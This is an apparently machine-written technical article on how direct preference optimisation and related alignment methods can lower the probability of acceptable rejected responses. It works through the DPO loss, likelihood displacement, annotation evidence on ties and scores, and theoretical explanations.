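# Over-penalisation of acceptable responses in direct preference optimisation and related alignment methods

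## How preference fine-tuning works, and what over-penalisation means

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between responses. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, further training on example answers to imitate. An annotator (a person or another model) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is called the chosen response. The other is called the rejected response. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give "winning" and "losing" as the other common names. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs with an ordinary classification loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler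 substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many variants followed.

A comparison shows which of two responses an annotator preferred, but not whether either was good. When an annotator compares two good summaries, the one not chosen is labelled as rejected, and training on that pair tends to make the model less likely to write it. A response is acceptable if a human judge would accept it as an answer to the prompt, whether or not another response is better. Over-penalisation occurs when preference training lowers the probability of acceptable responses without an offsetting rise in the probability of equally good ones. Whether DPO and related methods do this depends on what their losses control, so this section explains the loss first.

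### From comparisons to the DPO loss

A language model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others by the same amount.

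The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links responses to annotators' choices. It assigns each response a score $r(x, y)$, called its reward, and makes the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ equal to $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1.39, the higher-reward response has an 80 per cent chance. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards does not change it.

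RLHF uses this in two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-reward responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. As Rafailov and colleagues recall, the best possible model under this objective has a known form:

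$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is that best model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities under $\pi^*$ add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible response. The step that makes DPO possible is to solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and to put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both responses and cancels. With $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected response and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, the loss on one pair is

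$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity $m$ is the margin: the log-probability gain of the chosen response over the reference model, minus that of the rejected response. Some papers, among them *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), multiply by $\beta$ first and call the product the margin, so with $\beta = 0.1$ their figures are a tenth of the size. At the start of training the model and the reference model are identical, every margin is zero, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. From there the loss on a pair falls if and only if its margin rises.

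### One margin, two very different models

This example compares two models that training might produce, using $\beta = 0.1$ and a prompt with only four possible responses. A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one, though a person would accept B. C is also acceptable and D is bad, but neither appears in a preference pair.

| | Reference model | Outcome one | Outcome two |
|---|---|---|---|
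| A (chosen, acceptable) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B (rejected, acceptable) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| C (unlisted, acceptable) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| D (unlisted, bad) | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Margin | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Total probability of acceptable responses | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

In outcome one the log-probability of A changes by $\log(0.10/0.30) = -1.10$ and that of B by $\log(0.01/0.25) = -3.22$. Both fall, but B falls by 2.12 more. In outcome two A gains 0.69 and B loses 1.43, so the difference is again 2.12. In both cases, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.212, $\sigma(0.212)$ is 0.553, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.593. The loss depends on the four probabilities only through the ratio of A's probability to B's in each model, which is 1.2 in the reference model and 10 in both trained models.

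Four probabilities that sum to one contain three free numbers, and a single pair constrains only one combination of them, so D's probability can end up almost anywhere. Under the reward formula above, outcome one is the best model for a reward function that scores D 0.25 higher than A. No label in the dataset contradicts that ranking, because no annotator compared D with anything. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise notes that, as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, a model can optimise the objective whatever probability it gives the chosen response. Which outcome training reaches depends on how an update aimed at one response changes the probabilities of the others.

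### Three falls that need separate names

The example contains three different events, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The probability of an acceptable rejected response can fall, as B's does in both outcomes. This is the loss's most direct effect, and how much it matters depends on how many rejected responses are acceptable.

The chosen response can lose probability during training, as A does in outcome one, where it falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces the preference loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen responses lower than it was at the start. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Suppose that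 in a third outcome A ends at 0.20, B at 0.02, C at 0.75 and D at 0.03. The margin is again 2.12 and the chosen response has lost a third of its probability, but acceptable responses now total 0.97. If people rate C as highly as A, this displacement is benign.

Finally, the probability of unlisted acceptable responses can fall, as C's does in outcome one, from 0.25 to 0.05. Most good answers to any real prompt belong to this group. Their probability is also the hardest to track because their text is not in the dataset, so someone has to sample responses from the model and judge them.

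### When lowering a rejected response is the intention

If A is better than B, moving probability from B to A improves the average answer, so a fall in B's probability is not by itself a sign of failure. There is also a practical reason to push rejected responses down. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen responses only, the log-probability of the rejected responses rose too. Learning to write dialogue made both kinds of response more likely, and the rejected response sometimes became more probable than the chosen one.

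The RLHF objective also lowers the probability of some acceptable responses by design. In the formula for $\pi^*$, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, a threshold that depends on the quality of the alternatives and not on whether the response is acceptable. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a similar condition for DPO itself, in which training lowers the probability of a response in the dataset when the current model overestimates its quality relative to the alternatives. The intended drop can be very large. Suppose four in five annotators prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then 1.39, and dividing by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives an optimal margin of 13.9, which multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about a million. With $\beta = 1$, the same preference would multiply it by four. At low $\beta$, the objective therefore requires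 a decent runner-up to nearly disappear. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin of 2.12 in the example corresponds to only a 55 per cent preference for A.

The case for lowering B weakens when the label overstates the preference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which every recorded label favours the same response. Bradley-Terry can fit a 100 per cent preference only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal probability of the rejected response is zero however strong the KL penalty is. They point out that this happens easily with little data: the true preference may be 80 per cent, but a handful of labels can all point one way. With one label per pair they always do. The penalty that was supposed to keep the model near its starting point then has no hold on B at the optimum, and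 one annotator's mild preference has the same target as a unanimous verdict. (RLHF is less exposed in practice, they argue, because reward models underfit such labels and never reach infinite rewards. The formal equivalence between the two methods has limits of its own, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that their optima differ when a condition on the data and the reference model fails.)

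A rejected response is over-penalised only if the probability it loses goes to something worse, even when its own probability falls to zero. In outcome two, B loses 0.19 and D loses 0.16, while A and C gain 0.35 between them, so the fall in B is fully offset. In outcome one, A, B and C together lose 0.64, and D gains all of it. The test's one limitation is that it treats equally good responses as interchangeable. A model that gives every user the same good answer passes, although some users would have preferred a different good answer. Detecting that loss requires a separate measure of diversity.

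### How the related methods use negative examples

Methods related to DPO differ in what lowers a response's probability and in what, if anything, keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the remedy Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the DPO loss with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. The loss therefore stops pushing the rejected response down once the margin reaches the target. The IPO loss still depends only on the margin, so, like the DPO loss, it is the same in outcomes one and two.

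SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and widens the gap between the average log-probability per token of the chosen and the rejected response, up to and beyond a target. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) observes that this controls neither probability directly. If A and B are equally long, SimPO's loss is also the same for both outcomes. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO; Hong and colleagues) distinguishes them because it trains on the chosen response with the ordinary supervised loss and adds a weak penalty based on the odds of the chosen against the rejected response. A fall in A from 0.30 to 0.10 therefore raises the supervised part of the loss.

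Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), does not need paired responses. Each response is labelled desirable or undesirable, and training lowers an undesirable response relative to a reference point that estimates how far the model has moved overall. This would suit acceptable runners-up well if someone labelled them desirable. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues converted preference datasets for KTO, they labelled every rejected response undesirable, which they call "a naive assumption, made for the sake of simplicity".

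The two reinforcement learning methods draw their negative examples from the model's own output. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, rejected responses are used only to train the reward model. The language model then writes new responses, and training lowers the probability of tokens whose estimated advantage, the surplus benefit of producing that token at that point, is negative. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the group. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a negative advantage in GRPO means a score below the group mean, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on a response's value relative to its peers. So in a group of eight acceptable responses with unequal scores, at least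 one gets a negative advantage. If all eight receive the same score, as happens when a checker marks every answer correct, none falls below the mean and the reward does not make any of them less likely.

### Four measures

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is at most zero, and a higher value means the response is more likely. Long responses have lower sums because they contain more tokens, so many papers divide by length and report an average. A fall of 0.69 in the sum halves the probability of the response. Log-probability is the only one of the four measures that can show whether a chosen or rejected response has itself become less likely.

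The margin combines two such changes, so it does not show the sign of either. It can rise when both responses become more likely, when both become less likely, or when the chosen one becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs that a model orders as the annotators did, and it is measured in two ways. Meng and colleagues report reward accuracy, which counts a pair as correctly ordered under DPO if the margin is positive. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses ranking accuracy, which requires the trained model to give the chosen response the higher probability outright. The two measures can disagree widely. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, almost half of the training pairs with a positive margin still had a lower average log-probability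 for the chosen response than for the rejected one. In the four-response example, both trained models score perfectly on both measures.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output to a baseline's. It is the only one of the four measures based on the text the model generates. Rafailov and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge and found that a DPO model's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time. Much of the literature from 2024 relies on two standard tests described by Meng and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500 technical problems. Both use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an OpenAI model's answers as the baseline. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled version, designed to remove the advantage of long answers.

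In the example, win rate distinguishes the two outcomes, which the loss and preference accuracy could not. If the reference model is the baseline, the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last, and a tie counts as half a win, then outcome one has a win rate of 20 per cent and outcome two has 68 per cent. But win rate is relative to the baseline, so a model can beat a poor baseline with unacceptable answers or lose to an excellent one with acceptable answers. A model judge is also only a proxy for the people whose acceptance is in question.

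## How often a rejected response is acceptable

Preference labels do not record absolute quality, so researchers have to estimate the share of rejected responses that are acceptable from other annotation data, such as ties, repeated votes and absolute scores. These data suggest that the share is not small, but they do not give a single figure, because the share depends on where one sets the threshold for acceptable and because most of the scores come from models rather than people.

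### Forced choices

If an annotation form has no option for a tie, one response is rejected even when both are good. The guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, require annotators to pick one response unless both score 1 or 2, in which case they may mark the pair as having no valid answer.

The annotators also wrote short justifications for their choices. About 49 per cent of these contain words associated with correctness, such as "accurate", and 31 per cent contain words associated with verbosity. An answer rejected for being too long may still be acceptable to most people. But the share of rejected answers that were acceptable can't be calculated from these figures, because they come from a keyword search and one justification can fall under several headings.

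When a dataset records only which response was preferred, it is hard to recover how close the choice was. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, where one dataset consisted of paired summaries of forum posts. They saw no obvious way to identify ties, so they trained a DPO model on the whole dataset and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied.

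### Ties and split votes

Some annotation systems do allow ties. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and then vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated the tie rate for every pair of models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one model or the other). The median rate was 11.4 per cent, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9 per cent. Among close pairs, where neither model won more than 60 per cent of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1 per cent, but this figure comes from few pairs (there were six close pairs among the 34 in Lee's main analysis). The votes also come from a dataset described in 2023, when models were much weaker.

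A tie may also mean two bad answers, and Lee's rates do not separate the two cases. A statistical model of ties that Chen and colleagues use, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, shows why a tie carries so little information about quality. It assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to perceive. If a response with reward $r$ has strength $\lambda = e^{r}$, the probability of a tie is

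$$p(y_1 \sim y_2) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2}{(\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2 + \nu\lambda_1)}$$

where the constant $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Multiplying both strengths by the same number leaves the result unchanged, so the formula gives two dreadful answers the same chance of a tie as two excellent ones. Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 3, which makes equally good responses tie half the time. Take the reward gap of 1.39, at which Bradley-Terry gives the better response an 80 per cent chance. With ties allowed, the better response wins 57 per cent of the time, the worse one wins 8 per cent, and the remaining 35 per cent are ties. On a form without a tie option, every one of those ties would produce a rejected response.

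*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from a system that lets voters choose "both are bad" as well as a tie. Voters chose "both are bad" in 17.0 per cent of votes and a tie in another 18.7 per cent. Since they could have chosen "both are bad", voters who chose a tie presumably found both answers tolerable by their own standards. If a dataset builder dropped the "both are bad" votes and forced a choice on the ties, at least 18.7 of every 83 remaining pairs, or about 23 per cent, would on this reading have an acceptable rejected response. The true share would be higher if some losers in the decisive votes were also acceptable. This calculation covers only one group of voters and their prompts, and the share in an actual training set could be quite different.

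Disagreement among raters is another sign that a comparison was close, but Arena data can hardly show it. Lee found that over 99.9 per cent of prompts for a given model pair had only one vote. Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images, does have repeated votes. Even after Lee removed the votes that reported no difference, 14.2 per cent of the 5,016 comparisons with at least ten remaining votes split 60 to 40 or closer.

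The figure for code is higher but harder to interpret. On BigCodeArena, where users can run the programs before voting, 27 of 66 model pairs were that close. Two models can split the votes evenly because their programs are equally good, or because each clearly wins on half the prompts. An even split is therefore weak evidence that any particular rejected program was acceptable.

### Scores of rejected responses

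Absolute scores are more direct evidence of whether a response is acceptable. UltraFeedback contains four responses to each prompt, which GPT-4 scored for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the paired version of the dataset uses the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three, so in about a third of pairs the rejected response has the second-highest score.

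*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that pairs built by this method on UltraFeedback's prompts have average scores of 4.75 for chosen responses and 3.81 for rejected ones. These averages don't show how many rejected responses would pass a given threshold. With a threshold of 4, none would pass if they all scored 3.81, but half would if half scored 4.7 and half 2.9, which also averages about 3.8. The rejected scores plausibly vary widely, because the smaller models in the pool sometimes produced high-scoring responses but frequently failed.

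In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) re-annotated five open DPO datasets (TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs and one called ORPO after the training method) and scored both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. In all but the code dataset, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the label may be wrong, the reward model may be wrong, or the responses may be too close in quality to rank. The researchers note that some UltraFeedback pairs have identical GPT-4 scores, so the choice between them is arbitrary. For HelpSteer, they built the pairs themselves from average human ratings, and the score differences cluster around zero. They conclude that most of these pairs contain similarly rated responses.

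This check has two weaknesses. The reward model's training data included UltraFeedback, so its agreement with the UltraFeedback labels may be inflated. A second reward model gave a broadly similar spread of differences on TuluDPO and ORPO. The second weakness is more serious for the question here, because a small difference in score is as consistent with two poor responses as with two good ones.

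The share of rejected responses that are acceptable also depends on how a dataset's builders obtain them. For Code-Preference-Pairs, the builders made the rejected programs by inserting bugs into working ones, so most should be unacceptable. But Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in which both programs function identically and the chosen one only has extra comments.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, come closest to reporting the share of responses that score above a stated threshold. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score responses from 17 models on a scale from 0 to 9, and 15 of the models averaged above 6. One version of their scoring instructions describes 6 to 7 as a strong response with minor room for improvement, and 4 to 5 as an adequate one with notable gaps. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt, score differences of 0 and 1 were the most common. A random pair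 from this pool would therefore often contain two responses that Llama rated almost equally, and in many cases rated well.

He and colleagues recommend pairs in which the chosen response scores at least 8 and the rejected one scores two or three points less, because such pairs trained better models in their ablations. Every rejected response in such a dataset must score 5, 6 or 7. All of them are therefore acceptable if the threshold is "adequate" (a score of at least 4), and none are if it is "exceptional" (at least 8). At a threshold of 6, the only unacceptable ones are those that score 5, which come from pairs with a chosen score of 8 and a difference of three. These proportions depend on the scoring model's judgement. The prompt that produced the scores also left out the verbal descriptions, so a 5 need not mean exactly "adequate".

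### How developers handle near-equal pairs

Many developers avoid close pairs, and Chen and colleagues cite two reports from 2024 as examples. Meta trained Llama 3 on pairs in which annotators had labelled the chosen response "significantly better or better", and discarded pairs of similar responses. For its Qwen2 models, Alibaba sampled several responses from the model being trained and paired the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The practice has some experimental support, since Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training reduced task performance.

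This kind of filtering should reduce the number of near-ties, but both standards are relative. An annotator can find one answer significantly better than another that is also good, and the lowest-scoring of several samples from a strong model may still satisfy most users. If a model improves while the selection rule stays the same, its rejected responses will tend to improve too.

More recently, Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix, a mixture of open datasets that keeps only pairs where the reward model agrees with the label. This filter removes doubtful orderings but keeps pairs in which an excellent answer narrowly beats a good one. They also select mainly for well-written prompts. In their data, better prompts went with higher rewards for both chosen and rejected responses, so this step probably raises the quality of the rejected responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* warns against raising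 that quality too far, arguing that pairs with very strong rejected responses give a weaker training signal.

So there is no common practice from which to infer how good a typical rejected response is. Djuhera and colleagues note that most developers of the largest commercial models do not disclose their preference pairs, so the open datasets may also be a poor guide to those models.

### Where to put the threshold

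In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models: a system maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, and only has to reach a threshold on the others. To see whether such a threshold exists for harmlessness, the researchers generated responses to prompts from a safety dataset and scored them with a reward model. The researchers divided the range of scores, from −36 to 0, into six equal bins and asked GPT-4 which responses in each bin were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless. The researchers infer that a system can treat a score of −12 as sufficient.

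The same procedure could define acceptability. Researchers would score a sample of responses, ask people which they would accept, and set the threshold at the score where the acceptance rate reaches a chosen level, say 90 per cent. They could then apply this threshold to the rejected responses in a dataset to estimate what share are acceptable.

The harmlessness experiment is only a proof of concept, however. Its description implies about 20 responses in each bin, or about 40 above the threshold, and the judge was a model. Harmlessness is also only one part of acceptability. For example, a refusal to explain how to boil an egg is harmless but doesn't help the user. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) covers several requirements at once by setting thresholds on UltraFeedback's separate property ratings. It does this for two uses, each with its own definition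 of a correct response.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* acknowledges that acceptable thresholds can vary widely across users, contexts and tasks, and therefore applies them when the model generates a response rather than during training. Thresholds can also change over time. "Both are bad" votes have become more common, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* attributes to the judges any part of the rise that its measures of prompts, models and interface don't explain. A response that annotators would have accepted in 2023 may disappoint users in 2026. A threshold is therefore workable for a stated task, group of judges and date, but a share of acceptable responses means little without those details.

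### From a label to a fall in probability

Even the exact share of rejected responses that are acceptable would not show how much DPO over-penalises them, because the DPO loss uses preference labels, not scores. It treats a pair that an annotator scored 9 and 8 the same as a pair scored 9 and 1.

Chen and colleagues point out that when two responses are truly tied, the ideal DPO model would keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. But if a forced choice labels one response as preferred, the loss decreases as that response becomes more likely relative to the other, as it does for any other pair. How much the rejected response's own probability falls depends on how the training updates affect the model.

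## Why the training loss can lower acceptable responses

The DPO loss constrains the difference between two log-probabilities but not either one alone, so the probability of good responses can fall. To explain why training would cause this, theorists study how an update aimed at one response changes the probabilities of others, but they disagree about the mechanism.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

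The DPO loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses shift by the same amount. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A model that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it if the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt are multiplied by the same factor and the remaining probability is divided in any way among responses outside the dataset.

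This freedom allows the probabilities to rise as easily as fall. Guo and colleagues give a plausible but unproven reason to expect a fall. After supervised fine-tuning, both responses in a pair are far more likely than meaningless text, so their probabilities have much more room to fall than to rise when further training erodes what the model learned earlier. Once the margin is large, the gradient (the direction and strength of the update) almost vanishes, and nothing brings the two probabilities back up.

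Their theorem shows which part of the loss leaves the freedom open. Consider an idealised DPO loss, averaged over all the pairs that one could draw from some distribution of responses, and write $r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ for the reward that the model implies. This loss has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

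where the score $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn competitor, minus one half. The left-hand term raises responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers those that win fewer, whether or not they are acceptable. The right-hand term holds the model back. It measures how far the model's implied preferences are from a fair coin, and it is smallest when all responses have moved by the same factor. This term needs no preference labels, so in principle it could cover every possible response. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, which leaves the rest of the distribution free.

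Guo and colleagues then consider a restraining term that covers all responses. At the optimum, if one exists, the probabilities of all unlisted responses change by the same factor relative to the reference model. Responses with a positive score change by a larger factor, and those with a negative score by a smaller one. Weighted by the reference probabilities, these factors average to one, so the largest must exceed one. With a single training pair, the largest factor belongs to the chosen response, so its probability would have to rise. Both trained models in the earlier four-response example break the same-factor rule, because C and D change by different factors. The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution, which a real network cannot.

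Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, find the same gap by starting from the RLHF objective. Its KL penalty runs over all possible responses. They prove that an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. The optimum of this weaker objective is easy to derive. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward of any unlisted response. Since the penalty does not touch unlisted responses, moving probability to the best of them earns $r_{\max}$ at no cost. A listed response therefore keeps probability only up to the point where its own marginal value equals $r_{\max}$:

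$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = r_{\max} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{e}\; e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$$

If some unlisted response has a reward at least as high as every listed one, the last factor is at most one. Every listed response, including the chosen one, then ends with at most $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability. In the four-response example, the limits would be 0.11 for A and 0.09 for B, and outcome one satisfies both. Pipano and colleagues prove the bound for a family of penalties called f-divergences, each defined by a generating function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old. The bound for each penalty is the value of $t$ at which $f$ is lowest. For KL, $f(t) = t \log t$, so the bound is $1/e$. They call a penalty displacement-resistant if $f$ is lowest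 at a value of $t$ that is one or above.

They consider the assumption about rewards mild because a prompt usually has two listed responses and a vast number of unlisted ones. It probably is mild, but it also makes the result less alarming. In this model, the lost probability goes to the unlisted response with the highest reward. If the rewards are accurate, that response is at least as good as the chosen one, and the displacement is harmless. Over-penalisation follows only if the rewards are wrong for unlisted responses, and the pairs contain no direct information about those responses. Both objectives lead to the DPO loss, but this does not imply that training ends at the optimum of the weaker one.

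Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) describe the gap differently in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They argue that because the normalising sum $Z(x)$ cancels in the derivation of DPO, the loss does nothing to keep the model's implied rewards on a consistent scale. In their example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The annotator prefers the second to the first, and the third is unlisted. Suppose training cuts the unnormalised scores of the first two to 0.05 and 0.10 and leaves the third at 0.30. The scores now sum to 0.45, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. The unlisted response's probability has more than doubled, although no update targeted it.

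Im and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's output layer always normalises exactly, so the normalisation they describe as missing is absent only from the loss. This amounts to the same freedom to shift both log-probabilities together. But their version extends more easily to SimPO, and they argue that no earlier explanation satisfactorily covers methods both with and without a reference model.

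### Would PPO avoid the problem?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot find every solution that minimises the DPO loss.

One half of the proof takes a reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible, and the language model that is optimal for it. By the formula for $\pi^*$, the rewards implied by that language model differ from the reward model's by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The language model's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already at the minimum.

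The paper's counterexample shows that minimising the DPO loss can produce a model that PPO cannot. The reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three responses, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because reducing the second response's probability to zero is enough to do so. PPO cannot reach this model, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response's probability at zero.

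The counterexample depends on that zero probability, and a language model never gives a sequence a probability of exactly zero. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that scores the third response only 0.54 above the first, and the second far below both, leads PPO to the same 0.1 and 0.9. No comparison in the data rules out that reward model. So the theorem shows that DPO has at least as much freedom as PPO, but the claim that it has strictly more depends on a case that does not occur in practice.

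The more practical difference is how the two methods treat unlisted responses during training. PPO applies both the reward model's score and the KL penalty to newly generated responses, a point Xu and colleagues stress. If an unlisted response starts to gain probability, PPO will sooner or later sample it and can correct the rise, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset never trains on it. How well the correction works depends on how accurately the reward model scores such responses.

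### Are the two pushes unequal?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, argue that DPO pushes the rejected response down harder than it pushes the chosen one up. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the two probabilities and $w = \sigma(-\beta m)$ for a weight that shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Differentiating the loss with respect to each probability gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\beta w}{\pi^+}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi^-} = \frac{\beta w}{\pi^-}, \qquad \frac{\partial L/\partial \pi^-}{\partial L/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

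If the chosen response has a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.01, the derivative for the rejected response is 30 times as large. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit (for $\beta$ below one), while the derivative for the chosen response goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. Because the two responses share many tokens, the probability of the chosen one is then likely to fall too, and it spreads to responses outside the dataset.

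The algebra is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts the model's parameters, and the gradient with respect to those is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+ - \nabla_\theta \log \pi^-\big)$$

The two log-probabilities have equal and opposite coefficients, so the two pushes are the same size in proportional terms, and they weaken together as the margin grows. The factor of 30 appears only because a change of 0.001 is a tenth of 0.01 but a three-hundredth of 0.30.

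The same point affects a comparison with reward models. Yan and colleagues show that when a reward model trains on a pair, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two rewards are equal and opposite. DPO's implied rewards, which are $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, have this property too, so it does not support their inference that methods based on reward models escape the imbalance. The difference is that a reward model's scores, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to a fixed total, so changing two of them does not require the others to change.

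Equal coefficients would not lower the chosen response's probability in a very simple model where each complete response has its own adjustable score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The total cancels in $\log \pi^+ - \log \pi^-$, so a DPO step raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Training this model on a single pair therefore always makes the chosen response more likely and changes the probabilities of all responses outside the pair by one common factor. Guo and colleagues derive this pattern for the complete loss, but ordinary DPO also produces it here. In this model, the underdetermined loss does not by itself make the chosen response less likely. For that to happen, something has to link the logits of different responses,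 as shared parameters do in a real network.

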